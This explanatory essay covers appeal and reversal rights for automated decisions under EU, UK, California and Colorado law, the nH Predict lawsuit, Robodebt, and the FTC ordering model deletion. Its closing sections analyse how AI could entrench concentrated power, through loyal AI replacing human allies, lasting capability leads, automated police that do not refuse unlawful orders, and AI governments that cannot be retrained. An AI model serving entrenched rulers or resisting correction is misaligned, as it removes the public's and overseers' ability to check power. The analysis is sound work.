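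Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask an organization that uses a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which a person took part. But it doesn't include a right to appeal, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 and is in a different chapter of the Act from the high-risk rules that the EU postponed to December 2027. However, companies can argue that it has no effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

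In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. Currently, a company that uses a contract to justify an automated decision must show that the decision is necessary for that contract, and a customer can object that a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal would remove that objection but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. It is separate from the AI Act changes that became law in July 2026. The existing Article 22 applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the change.

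### The UK, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can leave most kinds of significant decision entirely to software if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These rules took effect in February 2026. The ICO's draft guidance from March, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), explains what organizations must do.

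Organizations have to give reasons specific to the person, not just repeat a privacy notice. A refused borrower might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the software identified. The borrower can then add evidence and ask for a review by someone with authority to change the decision. The organization must respond within a month, or three months if the case is complex. The UK Information Commissioner's Office advises organizations to track how often reviewers change decisions.

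Under both the UK rules and Article 22, these rights do not apply if a person played a meaningful part in the original decision. A claimant can therefore have fewer rights under data protection law when a caseworker reads the file carefully and gets it wrong than when software does. The claimant may still be able to appeal under other laws.

New rules in California and Colorado take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's apply only when software makes a significant decision without real human involvement, and only to businesses that are large enough or handle enough personal data. These businesses must notify people in advance, and people can ask how the software used their information and what it produced. The business must also let them opt out of automation or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Among other exceptions,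 this last duty doesn't apply to some hiring software that only assesses ability and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, so an applicant like Behm might get no appeal.

Colorado's law covers more decisions because it applies whenever software "materially influences" the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives companies 30 days after an unfavorable decision to describe it and the software's role in it. People can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's output.

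California's rules would not help the retired teacher because they don't cover insurance. Colorado's definition includes insurance claims, but companies have to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Larkfield might argue that reviewing small claims costs too much. Colorado's law also doesn't require companies to correct predictions or scores, and it lets them withhold trade secrets if they tell the customer they are doing so. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights, so the teacher could not sue under this law if Larkfield ignored her.

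The governor signed Colorado's law in May 2026, replacing a 2024 law that had never taken effect. A lawsuit by xAI could delay the new one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state was still working on the detailed rules in late October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the duty to comply. The attorney general has instead promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise is too vague for businesses to rely on. The promise also suggests that consumers shouldn't expect much help with ordinary violations at first.

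| | Which decisions | Reasons | Human review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Solely automated, with serious effects | Yes | Yes | In force; Commission has proposed changes |
| EU, AI Act Article 86 | High-risk AI, even if a person takes part | Yes | No | Unclear whether it has any effect yet |
| UK | No meaningful human involvement, with serious effects | Yes | Yes | In force |
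| California | Software substantially replaces a person | On request | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | Software materially influences the outcome | Role of the software, within 30 days | If commercially reasonable | Due to start January 1, 2027 |

### How many mistakes appeals correct

Even a good appeals process corrects few mistakes if few people use it. If Larkfield wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, customers appeal 10% of the refusals, and 80% of those appeals succeed, 80 customers get their money and 920 don't. The calculation is simple:

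Share corrected = share appealed × share of appeals that succeed

Perfect reviewers would correct only 20 more refusals, while doubling the number of appeals would correct another 80.

With these numbers, Larkfield also has little reason to improve its software. If each wrongful refusal saves it $5,000, it saves $5 million and pays back only $400,000 in successful appeals. Wrongful refusals would stop being profitable only if each successful appeal cost Larkfield at least 12.5 times the original claim.

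Medicare Advantage insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. About 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, were therefore at least partly reversed.

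Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends a missing document. But if one in five of the unappealed denials was wrong, there would be almost twice as many of those mistakes as reversals. The figures cover decisions by both people and software, so they are better evidence about appeals than about AI.

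Results for 2025 suggest that outside review affects outcomes. They cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2024 figures. The table uses data from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

| Type of insurance | Appeals that succeeded, 2025 | Automatic outside review if the insurer rejects the appeal |
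|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care (for people with low incomes) | 47% | No |
| Federal marketplace plans (which people buy themselves) | 43% | No |

When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal. The three kinds of insurance differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that independent review causes the higher success rate.

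### The nH Predict lawsuit

A case against UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, may test what patients can do when they suspect that software denied their care. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, built the software, nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

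The patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements. They also allege that about 90% of appeals succeeded but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, every 1,000 denials led to about two appeals and two reversals. The 90% figure covers only the patients who appealed, so it is not the tool's "error rate", as social media posts have called it.

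Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites reporting that naviHealth told staff in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's estimate, and that they risked discipline if they missed the target. If so, those employees had little real authority. But a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's Optum division said the tool doesn't make coverage decisions and only helps families and care providers plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

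No court has decided who is right in the patients' case against UnitedHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (February 2025) dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them. The judge allowed the patients to pursue their claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

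The patients have also gained access to evidence that an ordinary appeal would not have provided. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care and how its internal AI board reviewed the tool. It can keep the source code, data and underlying medical guidelines secret.

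The order cites a 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This timing supports the patients' case but doesn't show how much of the increase the tool caused.

The patients have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone in the same position. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) puts the trial-ready date at around December 6, 2027. That is more than four years after the case began, too late to help a patient who needed another month in a nursing home.

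### Beyond individual appeals

Even after the teacher wins her appeal, Larkfield's software can keep classifying old water stains as slow leaks. A law could require the company to find and correct other refusals caused by the same fault. If the fault caused 300 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals, about 24 of the 80 successful appeals would involve it. Correcting the other 276 would raise the total number of corrected refusals from 80 to 356. This works only if someone identifies the fault, so appeals officers need to record why they overturned each refusal.

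Appeals also favor people who have time, education or a lawyer. A group action, such as the one the UnitedHealth patients want to bring, can help people who would never sue alone. EU law also lets approved consumer organizations sue on behalf of people whose data rights a company has violated. But group actions are slow, and US courts usually allow them only if the members' cases have enough in common, so Larkfield could try to block one by arguing that every flooded kitchen is different.

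Under automatic review, a second person would check every refusal, whether or not the customer complained. These reviewers would miss more mistakes than appeals officers do, because they would see only the evidence Larkfield already had. If they caught half, they would still correct 500 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals.

| Approach | Wrongful refusals corrected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Individual appeals | 80 |
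| Appeals, plus a duty to correct the same fault elsewhere | 356 |
| Automatic review of every refusal | 500 |

Automatic review costs more than waiting for complaints, and the reviewers would overturn some correct refusals. Automatic review makes the most sense when a wrongful refusal could ruin someone, or when the people affected rarely appeal. Customers would still need a way to appeal after the review, since the teacher's best evidence might be a plumber's report that Larkfield has never seen.

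AI alone could raise appeal rates, because a chatbot can write a competent appeal in minutes for someone who can't afford a lawyer. Reviewers may then get more appeals than they can read. Suppose Larkfield refuses 10,000 claims a year and its appeals officers have 1,000 hours to review appeals. They can spend an hour on each case if 10% of refused customers appeal, but only six minutes if everyone does.

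Even then, the hurried officers might correct more wrongful refusals than before. If they recognized only 40% of them, they would correct 400, five times as many. But they would also approve more bad claims, and urgent cases could get stuck in the queue. Larkfield might then let software decide the appeals as well, which would leave customers without the human review they had asked for.

A fee would reduce the number of appeals, but it would discourage poor customers most, even if winners got their money back. Larkfield could instead put urgent cases first and group similar appeals. An officer could spend a whole day on one disputed water stain, then apply the ruling to every customer with the same problem.

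## Reversing decisions and undoing their effects

When the retired teacher wins her appeal, Larkfield changes the decision in her case. It may also need to repair the harm to her, correct similar refusals and withdraw the software, with each step usually harder than the one before.

### Four kinds of reversal

Changing one result is usually the easiest. Larkfield needs one officer to make the decision and one payment to carry it out.

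Repairing the harm also takes information and cooperation from outside the company. Larkfield needs the teacher's paperwork to calculate the interest she paid on her loan. Other insurers may have copied the refusal and raised her premiums, so Larkfield would have to find them and persuade them to change their files.

Correcting every similar case means finding people who never complained. Suppose the software mistook old water stains for slow leaks in 300 claims, but recorded "slow leak" as the reason in 2,400. To find the 300, someone has to review all 2,400 sets of photographs, which takes 1,200 hours at half an hour each. Some of the 300 customers will have moved or thrown away their evidence, and any of them may also have a loan and a bad record.

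Withdrawing the system affects everyone, including people it treated correctly. Larkfield dismissed its whole claims department, so if it switches off its claims software, it has nobody to handle the next claim for a burst pipe. Its managers might therefore reasonably leave faulty software running while engineers repair it. A company that had kept a manual process ready could withdraw its software in an afternoon, but could still spend years tracing the harm it caused.

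### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia needed all four kinds of reversal after Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of what happened.

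The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year, its staff picked about 20,000 cases with large differences, checked the files and contacted the people involved. In 2015, the government approved a plan to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years, mostly online and with as little staff time as possible. The plan was the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

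The law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but employers often reported only a total for the year. The software prompted people to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, or confirmed that the total was right, the software spread the total evenly over the period, much as Michigan's agency did with quarterly wages.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job. For the other half, she correctly declared no income and received A$550 a fortnight in benefits. Averaging would treat her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight. If someone with that income qualified for only A$50, the department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits, a total of A$6,500. A 10% penalty would bring the debt to A$7,150, although she owed nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income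 averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide.

The woman could clear herself with payslips, but she might need ones from five years earlier, and the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff also deliberately left the responsible team's phone number off the letters. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system had debts based on averaging. Some of them had been overpaid, but averaging couldn't show which ones or how much they owed.

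### Who warned, and when

Government lawyers raised doubts before the scheme began, and the warnings continued until it ended.

| When | Who | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | Averaging might conflict with the law | The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare groups | Averaging was producing wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
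| January 2017 | A whistleblower | Staff could not check results against evidence people had already provided | The department called the claims incorrect |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal | Averaging alone can't prove a debt | The department corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | The law didn't allow averaging | Officials left the advice in draft |
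| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | Averaging alone couldn't establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it two months later |

The whistleblower also listed specific faults, such as counting the same income twice, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

The department corrected individual debts to avoid having to correct them all. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that an appeal to the next level would have made them public, but the department didn't appeal. When a woman took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

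The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, might have stopped Robodebt in 2017. Officials misled his office about the 2014 legal advice, and he reported that the software calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had colluded to hide its lack of a legal basis.

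The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled colleagues in another department during preparation of the 2015 proposal, and the other misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not have used key admissions from its investigation.

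### Refunds, settlements and what they left out

The government withdrew the method with a single announcement in November 2019, but took longer to correct the existing cases. In 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose a class action, it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The debts it canceled totaled A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice* gives similar sums and estimates that about 433,000 people had received illegitimate debts.

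Compensating victims for the harm has taken longest. A first settlement added about A$112 million, but this covered only interest, and about half the victims stood to get less than A$100, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The royal commission then uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the settlement. The victims' lawyers appealed, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

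A judge approved that deal in June 2026, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people had registered for a share, which averages A$3,800 each. Parliament exempted the payments from tax and income tests in September, so they won't reduce anyone's benefits. The payments are due by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The lawyers' financial backer is still disputing a ruling that halved its A$71 million commission, and it appealed in August, according to Caulfield (2026) in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

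The number of people who registered was only about a third of the number who had received refunds. Some people may not have qualified, but the method of contact probably also discouraged registration. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the agency sent the notices by mail, email, text message or government inbox. It is the successor to the department that had sent the false debts, so some people had good reason to ignore its letters.

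SBS News puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Refunds and both settlements total about A$1.4 billion, so the larger figure probably includes canceled debts, which the government had no right to collect.

Refunds could not undo all the harm. According to the BBC's *Robodebt*, people took out loans, sold their cars or spent their savings to pay within weeks. A refund years later could repay the price of a car, but it could not restore a job that the owner lost because they could no longer get to work. Some people who had received debt notices died by suicide. The royal commission found that neither department reviewed the debts as a whole in response to these deaths.

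### What makes reversal possible

Stock exchanges have reversed thousands of transactions within hours. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour, while automated traders sold rapidly or stopped trading. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. That evening, the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the worst of the plunge.

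Existing rules let the exchanges cancel obvious errors, and their records showed who had traded what, and when. Buyers and sellers had three days to hand over the money and shares, so the exchanges could cancel most trades before either changed hands. But the exchanges chose the 60% threshold only after the crash, and someone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price got no relief. A trader who had bought shares cheaply and resold them could also have the purchase cancelled and still owe the shares to the next buyer.

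Decisions about people's benefits or insurance are harder to cancel because their effects quickly spread beyond the organization's own records. Still, if Larkfield keeps the data behind each refusal and the version of the software that made it, engineers can confirm the fault, rerun the 2,400 "slow leak" claims on a corrected version, and send only the changed results to a person. Because Larkfield rents its model, it would also need the supplier to keep the old version.

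A delay gives people time to object before a decision does damage. Under Robodebt, people still receiving benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department automatically began withholding part of their payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows collection. Delays can also do harm, so delaying debt collection makes more sense than delaying emergency aid.

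An organization can withdraw a faulty system more easily if it has a working alternative and staff who still know the task. Larkfield could keep 60 of its 600 claims staff and have them settle a tenth of all claims by hand. At $80,000 each, they would cost $4.8 million a year, about 3% of the $140 million that automation added to its profits in the original example. These employees could train others in an emergency, and comparing their decisions with the software's would help reveal its mistakes.

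Someone also needs the authority to order an automated system stopped. Australia's Ombudsman could only recommend changes to Robodebt, and each tribunal ruling settled a single debt. The royal commission suggested a body with power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions. That would be useful, but a body with only those powers could not stop another scheme like Robodebt.

### Deleting a model

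The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete AI models as well as data. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it had accused of misleading customers about facial recognition and keeping their photographs after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs and any models it had built with customers' images. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order and paid $1.5 million over an app that the FTC said had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

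If a company deletes only the unlawful data, it still has a model that learned from that data. Training spreads each photograph's influence across many of the numbers that make up the model, so engineers can't simply find and remove one person's contribution. The most reliable remedy is to delete the model and train a new one without the unlawful data. This also takes away much of what the company gained by breaking the law.

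Deleting a model doesn't recall copies that other people have already downloaded, or change decisions the model has already made. Regulators can also order deletion much more easily for a photo app than for a model that hospitals and tax offices use every day. A developer could argue that deleting such a model would hurt its users more than the unlawful training hurt anyone. This argument gets stronger as more people depend on the model, which gives developers a reason to gain users quickly before regulators act.

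### How concentrated power becomes entrenched

Whole arrangements of power can also become entrenched, meaning that the people who lose from them can no longer change them. Stead and Hobbs describe several ways AI could cause this, each of which removes something that has helped people dislodge the powerful.

Leaders might no longer need human allies if loyal AI systems did the same work. Nobody close to a leader would then have the means to remove him. Today even a dictator relies on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who can turn against him together, and a chief executive relies on a board and senior managers.

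Ordinary people might lose the leverage their work gives them. Stead and Hobbs add that people would also lose market power. A boycott achieves little against a company that sells mainly to other automated companies.

A capability lead might last. Suppose one developer is a year ahead, and its AI lets it advance at twice its rival's speed. Two years later, it is ahead by three years of the rival's work. But if the rival speeds up as much when it reaches the same point, it stays only one year behind. To make its lead last, the leader therefore has to keep others from following, for example by buying up chips or hiding its methods.

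Finally, a country might depend so heavily on one supplier that even a newly elected government couldn't risk breaking the company up. A second supplier or a trained reserve of staff would reduce this problem, as either would for Larkfield.

### Whether such power would be permanent

Hadshar gives the loss of leverage as one reason to expect extreme concentration to last much longer than past tyrannies. Another is that human dictators die, while a government run by AI could preserve a dead ruler's values. Also, if a single power dominated the world, no foreign rival could bring it down.

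Many arrangements that looked permanent did not last. In 1911, the US Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies. By then, new oil fields and rivals had cut its share of US refining from about 90% to less than two-thirds. AT&T, which dominated US telephone service, gave up its local networks in 1984 after an antitrust suit that began in 1974. Telephone service continued because the new companies kept the same workers and equipment.

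Both breakups needed a government that could enforce an order against a powerful company. Governments could keep that power even with advanced AI, provided the courts, police and army don't run on the company's systems. Competition could survive if rivals can still get chips. But breaking up a company doesn't necessarily spread its wealth. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in the new companies, and its founder, John D. Rockefeller, became richer.

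The fall of past regimes is less reassuring. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, East Germany. The security forces held back, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Automated police might hold back only if someone had trained them to refuse unlawful orders. A foreign power's decision whether to intervene could still matter, but only while more than one great power existed.

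Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975. His chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, then helped move the country to free elections in 1977. An AI government trained to follow Franco's wishes might never have held those elections.

A ruler who wanted AI to preserve his wishes would have to decide, though, whether to let anyone retrain it. If he did, his successors could change its goals, but if he didn't, nobody could correct it when it malfunctioned, and he would face that risk himself. Rivalries would probably continue too, since the few people who controlled the machines could still turn against one another even if AI replaced the generals.

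Permanence also requires an extremely low risk of collapse. If the chance that an arrangement ends in any given year is p, its chance of lasting n years is:

Chance of lasting = (1 − p)^n

A regime with a 1% risk of ending each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. The yearly risk would have to stay below 0.07% for it to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. People who expect such a regime to be permanent can reply that AI would keep lowering the risk. We can't rule this out from history, because no past ruler could replace everyone who might disobey.

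The historical cases give good reason to doubt that concentrated power would last forever, but much less reason to expect it to end soon. A regime that lasted a century would outlive almost everyone who lost power when it began.
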